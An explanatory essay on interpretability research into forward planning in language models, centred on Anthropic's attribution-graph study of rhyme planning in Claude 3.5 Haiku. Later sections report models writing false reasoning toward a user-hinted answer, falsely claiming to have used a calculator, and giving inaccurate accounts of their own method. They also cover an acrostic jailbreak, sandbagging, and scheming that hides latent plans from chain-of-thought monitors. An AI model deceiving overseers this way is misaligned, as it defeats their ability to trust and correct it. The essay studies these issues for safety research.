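# What evidence of forward planning inside language models implies for alignment

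## How a language model writes, and how attribution graphs trace it

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and its basic training consists of predicting the next one. Even so, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, often chooses the rhyme that will end a line of verse before starting the line, then writes toward it. People disagree about what this implies for AI alignment. Some conclude that a model's text is a poor guide to what the model is doing, others that its hidden computations can be inspected, and others that picking a rhyme early has little to do with safety.

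Alignment has no agreed definition. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats it as the problem of building AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should all match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists still mostly do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research addresses only behaviour, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." A plan inside a model is interesting partly because it might provide evidence about the goals and values that this research leaves out.

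Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lays out a range of possibilities for how hard alignment is, meaning how much work it takes to build a system that behaves as intended and to know that it does. At the optimistic end, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient. At the pessimistic end, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and nobody should build one. In between, success is possible but takes a large scientific effort. For the harder part of that middle, Anthropic's best bet was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025 adapted from an internal Anthropic document, gives a reason for that bet. More capable models can act aligned more convincingly during tests, so judging them by behaviour is likely to get harder, but there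 is no equally basic reason why inspecting their internals must get harder too. On this view, evidence of hidden planning makes alignment look harder if it means that outputs reveal less than developers assumed, and easier if it gives overseers something else to inspect.

### From tokens to text

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a type of neural network. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and then works on those lists layer by layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token position separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions. Each layer adds its result to a running total at every position,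 called the residual stream. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are called its activations there.

After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a line of ten tokens takes ten forward passes.

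Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It cannot do more for a hard word, but it can do part of the work at earlier tokens. Attention lets each position draw on activations from earlier positions, including activations that never affected any visible word. If the network works out a rhyme at the end of line one, the result stays available throughout line two.

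Training can produce such early work even though the network learns by predicting the next token. It predicts every token of a text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the total error, L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓⱼ is the error of the prediction at position j. Because a later position j reads from position i through attention, ℓⱼ depends partly on what the network computed at i. The algorithm therefore adjusts the computation at i to reduce ℓⱼ as well as ℓᵢ, so training rewards work at i that helps only with the prediction at j. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the features that help with the next token happen to help with later ones too, without the model preparing for them.

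To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained some networks "myopically", blocking the adjustment from passing back to earlier positions. In one artificial task, the network received a stream of random numbers. Usually it only had to repeat the current number, but with probability p the right answer was a sum of sines, one for each of the ten previous numbers. A small network can't easily compute all of that at once, so it does better if it computes each number's sine when the number arrives, even though the sine doesn't help with the answer due at that moment. The normally trained network learned to do this even at p = 0.01, where about nine times in ten a given sine would never be needed. Its error at that setting was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero.

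The effect was much weaker on ordinary text. Small models such as GPT-2 did little pre-caching, but the amount grew with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way such features can arise. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it is useful at one position will also run at positions where it doesn't help predict the next token. The researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and traced which parts of the training signal had built its internal representation of the board. For squares with no bearing on the next legal move, pre-caching and shared parameters both had a measurable effect, but the signal from the next token did not.

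So next-token training leaves room for planning. Whether a particular model plans is a question about its activations, and those are difficult to read.

### Neurons, features, and tests of what a model uses

Individual neurons in the MLP layers are mostly a poor unit of analysis, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so have to spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore usually look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, in effect a weighted combination of many neurons, that tends to stand for one recognizable concept, such as "rabbit". People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion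 of exactly what a feature is "remains fuzzy".

The easiest way to look for a particular piece of information in a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the information from them. For example, a researcher could train a probe to predict the last word of a poem's second line from the activations at the end of the first. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, note that attention may have copied a trace of the first rhyme word to that position without any later computation reading it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though this would not count as planning.

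To find out which activations a model uses, a researcher has to change them and see how the output changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If the model is completing a couplet that rhymes on "fright", the researcher can copy in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, at a single layer and position, and see whether the new line switches to that rhyme. If it does, the activations at that spot help cause the output. In steering, the researcher edits activations directly, for example by suppressing one feature or adding another.

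Both methods require researchers to guess where to intervene, and neither maps how the model got from prompt to answer. Attribution graphs are designed to provide that map.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, explains how to build one.

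Building an attribution graph starts with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers. The transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output using features, only a few of which may be active at once. The feature activations at a layer are a = JumpReLU(W·x), where x is the residual stream at that layer, W is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. A second set of learned weights converts the active features into an imitation of the MLP output. Training penalizes the squared difference between this imitation and the real output. It also penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features inactive on any given token.

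Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. When a model reinforces a concept across many layers, the graph can therefore show one feature instead of a chain of near-duplicates. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, about 235 features are active per token, and its imitation of the MLP outputs has a normalized error of 21.7%.

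Next, the researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers. This replacement model drifts from the original when run by itself, because small errors compound from layer to layer. So for each prompt they build a corrected version. They record the original model's attention patterns on that prompt, meaning how much each position reads from each other position, and hold them fixed. They also insert error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. However, the error nodes guarantee this match and nobody can interpret them, and the two models may still produce the same output through different mechanisms.

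After the substitution, with attention patterns and a few scaling factors held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a weight, A = a × w. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2 to it. All contributions to a feature, including those from prompt tokens and error nodes, add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. Researchers can therefore work backward from the output token, tracing where each node's input came from.

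The full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so a person groups features that play the same role into "supernodes". For example, in a prompt asking for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. These were grouped into one supernode because all that mattered was that the word starts with D.

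Interpreting an attribution graph takes a good deal of human judgment and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a few hours of work even for prompts of only tens of words. The labels people give to features can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because such sums tended to follow it in the example texts. The feature actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

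The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the last step is to test it by steering the original model. If the graph shows feature group A promoting group B, and B promoting a certain word, then suppressing A in Claude should weaken B and make the word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groupings before they measure these effects. They give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Effects on intermediate features are weaker evidence because the way they intervene guarantees some of them.

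Even when an attribution graph works, it shows what information moved between positions but not why, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to explain some of these movements. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups can check the approach themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools for open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

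### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a small example. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The graph showed some of both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "say Austin", while a parallel shortcut led to the answer without going through Texas.

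The steering tests supported the two-step path. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then used a matching prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Memorizing the original sentence would not produce that answer. Similar swaps worked for some places that are not US states, though these sometimes needed stronger steering.

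This reasoning shapes the model's answer but appears nowhere in its text. "Texas" is an intermediate step and not yet a plan, because it helps the model find the next token rather than prepare a later word.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly, with two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a later word, at least two tokens ahead, causes the model to output that word.
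- **Backward planning:** the same representation also shapes the words before the target so that they lead up to it.

They use the term "latent planning" for planning that a model carries out in its activations without writing it down, and only when the model meets both conditions. In their example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. For this to count as backward planning, the "Austin" representation would also have to cause the model to write "is" in between. That is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas.

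The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on whether the next noun is "accountant" or "bookkeeper", so a model that has already selected "accountant" can use that word to choose "an". A rhyming couplet requires more planning because a whole line has to lead up to its last word.

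## The rhyming couplet experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model, set to output its most likely token at every step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about someone grabbing a carrot. A model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then looking for a last word that both rhymes and fits. Or it could plan, picking a possible last word before it starts the line and then writing a line that can end in that word. Improvising is riskier because the words already written can leave no good ending. After "He put it in his basket and went", for example, it is hard to think of a word that rhymes with "grab it" and finishes the sentence.

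By Anthropic's account, the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected the graph to contain two parallel paths, one promoting words that rhyme and one promoting words that make sense, which would meet at the end of the line and together favour "rabbit". They found something else, which counts modestly in favour of the result because people group the features in these graphs by hand and could easily find a pattern they were hoping for.

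### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers built the first graph backward from the output "rabbit", which the model produces in the forward pass that ends at "starving". An important group of features was active six words earlier, on the newline token that ends the first line. An improvising model should work out the rhyme at "starving" instead.

Features active on "it", at the end of "grab it", activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". Those in turn activate features for specific words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features are active on the newline, before the model writes any of the second line. Later, at "starving", they promote "say rabbit" features, which make "rabbit" the most likely next token.

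The full graph is more complicated. Some groups of features promoted words with an "ab" sound, which may be why the candidates rhyme with "grab it" and not just with "it". One feature late in the network made "rabbit" less likely, while promoting the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often see features that activate just before a word and make that word less likely. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why the features are so common.

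The newline is a convenient place to store a rhyme because it is the last position before the new line starts, so the model can attend to it while writing every word of that line. It also has little meaning of its own to represent. The same researchers found important information on newlines and punctuation in several other tasks. For example, features for harmful requests are often active on the newlines after a user's message. Earlier work by other groups had found that models store information about sentiment on commas.

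The features for the planned words were active only on the newline. The model apparently doesn't carry "rabbit" from word to word, and later positions attend to the newline to retrieve it when it is needed. The graph doesn't show why they attend there.

### Steering the last word

To test the graph, the researchers steered the original model at the newline. They suppressed the features for planned words or for the rhyme, or injected features for other words and rhymes, and measured how the probability of the last word changed. In further experiments, they let the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples for each intervention.

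When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is more informative than if the line had ended in some other word, because "habit" was the other candidate in the graph. The words before the ending also changed. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit". Changing only the last word would have produced "like a starving habit", which makes no sense.

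Suppressing the rhyme had a different effect, making the line end in "jaguar", according to Perrigo's TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. The word doesn't rhyme with "grab it", but it fits the meaning because a jaguar can be hungry. This fits the idea that rhyme and meaning contribute separately to the choice of word, although a single completion is weak evidence.

The researchers also injected a feature for "green", which doesn't fit the rhyme and has little to do with rabbits. The model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The researchers had found this feature in a separate poem, where it played the same planning role, but it is also active on the word "green" in many other contexts, even when the word is misspelled. So the model doesn't seem to need special features for planning rhymes, at least in this case. It can use its ordinary representation of a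 word, and having that representation active on the newline makes the word a target for the next line.

### Why the position matters

If the model stores its plan at the newline, steering should work only there. The researchers tested this by applying the same intervention at each token in turn. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and recorded the probability of a different last word. Only steering at the newline had an effect.

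Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits this result into three claims:

- Steering works at one position and not at others.
- That position is the newline, well before the rhyme word.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim would be true of an improvising model too. If steering worked only at "starving", right before the last word, it would be pushing directly on the next token and wouldn't show whether the model had chosen that token earlier. Only the other two claims point to planning. Similarly, Ma and Rui call a position a causally active planning site only if activation patching there substantially redirects the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues steered selected features instead of patching, but their test has the same logic.

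When "green" was injected at the newline, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote it at the end of the line, after words that led up to it. This suggests the injection did more than make the model more inclined to say "green". If that were its only effect, the word should have come out straight away, because the newline is also the position from which the model predicts the first word of the new line. Jacopin saw this in small open models, where the injected word almost always opened the line.

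The position test used only one poem, and Lindsey and colleagues don't state how strongly they steered. The size of such effects can depend heavily on steering strength. In Jacopin's tests, the strength that worked best varied by a factor of 25 across combinations of model and transcoder. Much stronger steering on Claude might also have had some effect at other positions, but we can't tell from the published result. I am therefore more confident that the newline is an important position in this couplet than that it is the only one.

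### The word "like"

The tests so far mostly concern the last word, so they mostly examine forward planning. Lindsey and colleagues looked for backward planning by building a second graph, which traces back from "like" in the middle of the line.

At that point the model has written "His hunger was", and the sentence could continue in many ways. In the graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted a group of comparison features, which are typically active just before phrases such as "like a". Hunger isn't literally a rabbit, so a line that starts with "His hunger was" and has to end in "rabbit" needs a comparison in between.

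Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line as well. The model dropped the comparison and wrote a transition that suited "habit". Hunger can be a habit, so the sentence no longer needs "like".

With this result, the couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. The representation of "rabbit" causes the model to write "rabbit" seven tokens after the newline and to write "like" earlier in the line.

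A model's wording varies from sample to sample, so a changed line need not result from a changed plan. Hanna and Ameisen later controlled for this in the Qwen-3 family of open models and found that steering the rhyme changed the earlier words more than ordinary sampling did, but only in the larger models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the better answer to this objection is how specific the change was. Random variation would change the wording, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a comparison just when the planned ending no longer required one.

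### Twenty-five more poems

Most of this evidence comes from one couplet, which the researchers chose to present because the method worked well on it. To test whether the effect was more general, they injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem received both words, which the paper doesn't specify, that would be 35 out of 50.

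Without steering, the rate would presumably be close to zero, because "rabbit" is an unlikely rhyme for "light" or "fall". In the published examples, the unsteered model uses ordinary rhymes such as "night".

The steered lines also show the model writing toward its new target. One poem begins, "Boxes of books, a reader's delight,". With "green" injected, the next line was "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." With "rabbit" injected, it was "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." The rabbit line is clumsy, but "hop and bounce" sets up "rabbit" several words before it appears, and the simile makes a rabbit fit in a poem about books.

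Neither line rhymes with "delight", so in these cases the injected word overrode the rhyme. The mechanism that writes toward the planned word doesn't seem to depend on whether the word suits the poem, at least when the steering is strong enough. In the unsteered model, rhyme constrains the choice earlier, when the sound features select the candidate words.

One of the published successes is a little puzzling because the line doesn't end with the injected word. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," the model with "rabbit" injected wrote a line ending in "a timid hare". Either the researchers counted closely related words as successes or they listed this example by mistake. If the steering did cause "hare", that suggests the "rabbit" feature represents something about the animal as well as the word. The model could then select a meaning first and the exact word later. One line isn't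 enough evidence to establish that, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

In the 30% of cases where steering at the newline failed, some trace of the original rhyme may have remained. *What's the plan? (2026)*, a study of open models, suggests that some information can pass directly from the last word of the first line to later positions, bypassing the newline. If Claude works similarly, the original rhyme could sometimes influence the output more than the injected word does.

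### Planning and prediction

The "rabbit" features might be only a forecast of how the line will end, in which case "planning" may be too strong a word. Language models learn to predict text, and a good predictor of rhyming couplets should have some idea of the ending in advance. A reader of the first line might similarly guess the rhyme without having any influence on it.

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons to think the model does more than forecast how the line will end. It represents several possible endings at once, and pushing it toward one of them changes what it writes. If the forecast played no part in producing the line, changing the forecast would leave the line the same. But removing the model's representation of "rabbit" changed the ending, the comparison and the adjective.

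The second reason matters most. Representing two candidates is compatible with a forecast, since any uncertain forecast covers more than one outcome. The graph shows both "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline, but it doesn't show the model comparing complete lines with those endings and picking the better one. The second candidate does give the model a fallback, because when researchers remove the first, the model already has another ending available and can build a coherent line around it.

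Nainani and colleagues turned the distinction between planning and improvisation into an explicit test. They look for a feature whose direction, when converted into token scores, ranks a future word among the highest. They then subtract a multiple of that direction from the residual stream at an early position, h → h − αw, where h is the residual stream, w is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. The model writes on from there. The feature passes if three things happen:

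- The next word changes.
- At least one word between the next word and the future word changes.
- The future word disappears from the text.

If the feature affects the future word only at the position immediately before it, they classify the case as improvisation. They exclude cases in which the future word already appears in the prompt, because the model might just be copying it, and cases in which steering produces nonsense.

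The couplet seems to satisfy the causal part of this test, with "like" as the next word and "rabbit" as the future word. When the researchers suppress "rabbit" at the newline, the model writes "a" instead of "like", the words after it change, and "rabbit" no longer appears. The prompt doesn't contain "rabbit", and the new line is coherent.

The couplet alone would not have shown whether Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It also produced a rhyme, ending its line in "a crunchy habit", but they found no sign of planning in their test.

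### Planned words in about half the poems

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, in which case the plan would exist but wouldn't appear in the graph. They also suggest that the model may sometimes write a line without planning its ending.

If the transcoder is the problem, Claude could be planning in nearly all its rhyming poems, and the method would be missing about half of that planning. If the model often improvises, the method could be catching most of the planning that happens. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth, and both could be partly right.

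In the 25-poem test, injecting a planned word at the newline worked in 70% of cases. If only half of all poems involved a mechanism for reading a planned word from the newline, it should have worked in about half at most. So, if the two sets of poems were similar, the mechanism probably exists in some poems where the researchers would have found no planned word. But this doesn't show that the model had made a plan in those poems, because it may be able to follow an inserted plan even where it would not have formed one itself.

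The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a planted word, not how often Claude plans. "About half" is how often the researchers could find a word that the model had chosen. Neither figure covers prose, code or conversation. The researchers describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show a mechanism operating in particular examples. They acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased which examples they could present.

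Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment in full, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, used a different method on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and again found a plan for "rabbit" at the newline after the same couplet's first line.

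## The first reading: the model decides before it writes, so its text can mislead

In the couplet experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked an ending and then wrote toward it. If a model can do this with a rhyme, it might also do it with a conclusion it wants to justify, or with a plan its developers would object to. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Models sometimes settle on an end point in their activations before they write the text that leads to it.
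2. They choose the words in between so as to reach that end point.
3. Text written this way can fit a decision without disclosing it, or can give a false account of how the model reached it.
4. The people and programs that oversee models mostly read text.
5. So a model with harmful aims could plan in its activations without alerting them.

The couplet supports the first two steps but not the third. It misleads nobody, because readers don't expect a poem to explain how its author found the rhyme. They do take a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, as an account of how the model got there. The best evidence for the third step is a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked toward an answer it had been given while appearing to calculate it.

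### A cosine worked out backward

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The model can't compute that cosine, at least not directly. The prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its steps, giving the cosine as 0.8 and multiplying by 5 to get 4.

In the attribution graph, the 0.8 traces back to the user's hint. Features for "4", from the suggested answer, combined with features for "5" and for dividing by 5. These activated features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, which made the model write an 8 after the decimal point. In effect, the model solved 5x = 4 for x and presented the result as a cosine.

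Anthropic describes the hint as incorrect. In radians, cos(23423) is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78. But 0.755 rounds to 0.8, so someone who checked the invented step to one decimal place would have accepted it. This match also raises the possibility that the model did estimate the cosine.

Two further tests make that unlikely. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8, and suppressing the 4 / 5 features made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. The researchers also changed the answer the user suggested, and each time the model's chain of thought ended at the new answer. If the model had estimated the cosine, its estimate should have stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

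For comparison, the researchers used a problem the model could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. The graph for this problem showed the model computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and getting 0.8 from that. Changing the hint led to some second-guessing in the text, but the model still computed the root correctly and reached the right answer. The model produced the same intermediate value, 0.8, in both problems, but got it from the question in this one and from the hinted answer in the other. A reader who couldn't work out the cosine would have had little chance of telling which method the model had used.

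In another version of the cosine problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, although the researchers can't rule out one that their method missed. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth, and they call the case with a hint motivated reasoning. The calculator claim is false but doesn't appear to serve a plan, so a model's text can mislead even when the model has decided nothing in advance.

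### Is this planning?

A reader commenting on Anthropic's announcement called faked reasoning a special case of planning ahead. In the cosine example, Claude starts from the hinted answer and finds steps that lead to it, much as it worked toward the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe this as planning for a single-token answer.

The comparison holds for backward planning but is weaker for forward planning, because the model chose "rabbit" and "habit" itself, whereas the user supplied the 4. The test Nainani and colleagues use would exclude the cosine case, since the target is already in the prompt. The case is therefore poor evidence that models privately settle on conclusions, but much better evidence that they can write false steps toward a conclusion they are given.

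Anyone reading the whole conversation could also see that the user had suggested 4, and might suspect that the model had gone along with it. The text concealed only how the model used the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about what they would find when they analysed it. These caveats do little to weaken the claim that a model's text *can* misrepresent its reasoning, since one good example is enough to show that. But the case can't show how often this happens when nobody has set it up.

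A more serious gap is that the graph holds attention fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. The researchers conjecture that features for using hints, or for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), might be involved. Whatever made the model attend to the hint is the closest thing in this example to a motive. Deferring too readily to a user's arithmetic is a fault that developers should fix, but the pessimistic argument is about a model that writes false steps to serve its own goals, and nothing in the graph suggests that Claude had such goals.

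### How Claude says it adds

The same researchers found another mismatch between text and computation when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, but when they asked how it got that, it described a method it hadn't used. This was the one taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The graph showed a different method. One group of features estimated the sum as something near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two to get 95. The researchers also made a graph for the conversational version of the question, to check that the wording hadn't changed the method, and found the same features.

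The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned, through training, a way of adding that no text had described. This false report is less sinister than the invented cosine. The model had no target answer to justify, its sum was correct, and it wrote the explanation afterward, so the explanation couldn't have affected the sum.

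An overseer, though, may find an innocent error harder to deal with than a lie. A developer could try to train a model not to deceive, but a model without access to its own method can't report it, however honest the model is. The addition example therefore supports a broader version of the third step: a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong even when it has no reason to hide anything.

### Decisions made before the reasoning

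Since the Claude study, other researchers have looked for decisions that models make before writing any reasoning. This work is more relevant to the pessimistic argument because the user doesn't have to supply the end point.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, decide whether to call an external tool. A simple probe could predict the decision from activations recorded before the model began its response, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. Steering the model along the direction the probe had found changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

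*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for final answers. Probes could read the answer before the chain of thought began, and steering along a probe's direction changed it. When steering pushed a model to a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false facts that supported the answer, and sometimes gave reasons from which the answer didn't follow. Quite often it did both, giving false premises that still didn't support the answer. That last pattern is a problem for the second step of the argument, because a model that was good at arranging text to fit a decision would give reasons that supported it, and a careful reader can catch reasons that don't.

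Even so, reading the text may add less than one would hope. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option, and looked for cases where the model adopted the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A language model that read the full chain of thought detected these cases no better than a probe applied before the chain of thought existed. (That a probe could do this at all is also the start of the case for the second reading.)

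Other results suggest the opposite. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen 2.5 models on 200 school-level maths problems, interrupting them after each written step and asking for the answer immediately. A model that had fixed its answer in advance should have been able to give it from the start. The paper found instead that the models computed the answer as they wrote, which counts against the view that the written steps played no part in producing it.

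*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can choose not to act, also found that the decision formed late. It used probes to try to read the decision at four points in the chain of thought, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three quarters of the way through, the score was still between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a classifier that used only the text (0.631). At the end of the reasoning, it rose to 0.976.

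Claude 3.5 Haiku does not always plan what it writes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that got the model to start answering a dangerous request by having it spell out a word from the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". The model wrote "BOMB". In the attribution graph, separate features promoted the individual letters, and nothing combined them into a word beforehand. The model had no representation of the word before writing it, so it had no opportunity to refuse. In this case, someone reading the output would have learned the word as early as someone inspecting the activations.

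The difference in tasks probably explains some of this disagreement. It is often clear from a question whether it calls for a web search, while a maths problem takes several steps to solve. Ma and Rui also caution against reading too much into early signals, because most of the open models they tested contained information about the rhyme at the newline but kept relying on the last word of the first line.

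All of this is consistent with the first step of the argument, which says only that models *sometimes* settle on an end point before writing. But it does rule out the general claim that models always decide first and write reasons afterward. On present evidence, whether they do depends on the task, and deciding early is hardest on the tasks where models most need to write things down.

### From hidden plans to scheming

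Hanna and Ameisen write that latent planning could allow models "to engage in scheming without alerting external monitors." They cite two papers, each of which supplies part of the reasoning for this claim.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as covertly carrying out multi-step plans to achieve misaligned goals, which are goals the developers didn't intend. In one of their examples, a model with very dangerous hacking abilities deliberately does badly on a test of those abilities so that its developers rate it as a medium risk. To do that convincingly, it would have to choose a wrong answer and write plausible work leading to it. The cosine case is a small-scale example of writing work to fit an answer already chosen.

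In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues say that the most worrying forms of scheming would probably involve two things: goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next, and substantial hidden reasoning in activations. If a model could reason only in readable language, they argue, scheming would be much easier to detect. They also break the overall risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable harm, if it does)

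Latent planning affects the first factor, because a system that can plan without writing is better able to scheme, and the last, because safeguards that rely on reading text would catch less. It has no obvious effect on the middle factor, which depends on what the system is trying to achieve. If that factor were close to zero, a large increase in the other two would add little risk.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in activations, so a clean transcript is not strong evidence of safety where a task doesn't require written reasoning. It also explains that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and attention can't send a late layer's result back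 to an early layer. The model can do that only by writing a token and reading it back in.

This limit still allows the hidden computations described so far. Dividing 4 by 5 takes very few steps, and so does finding a rhyme for "grab it". A plan to deceive evaluators over many days would probably take far more. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question, but think that many of the most severe harms likely require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other methods, so their paper supports a warning more than it supports the full pessimistic conclusion.

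The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* (2025). The essay is about a separate Anthropic study, not the attribution graphs, in which reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them. Mowshowitz concludes that monitoring the surface of the chain of thought "won't work when it counts", and expects models to get relatively better at reasoning in ways people can't follow. He isn't reassured that the models weren't concealing anything on purpose, since they had no incentive to hide their reasoning and still didn't report it.

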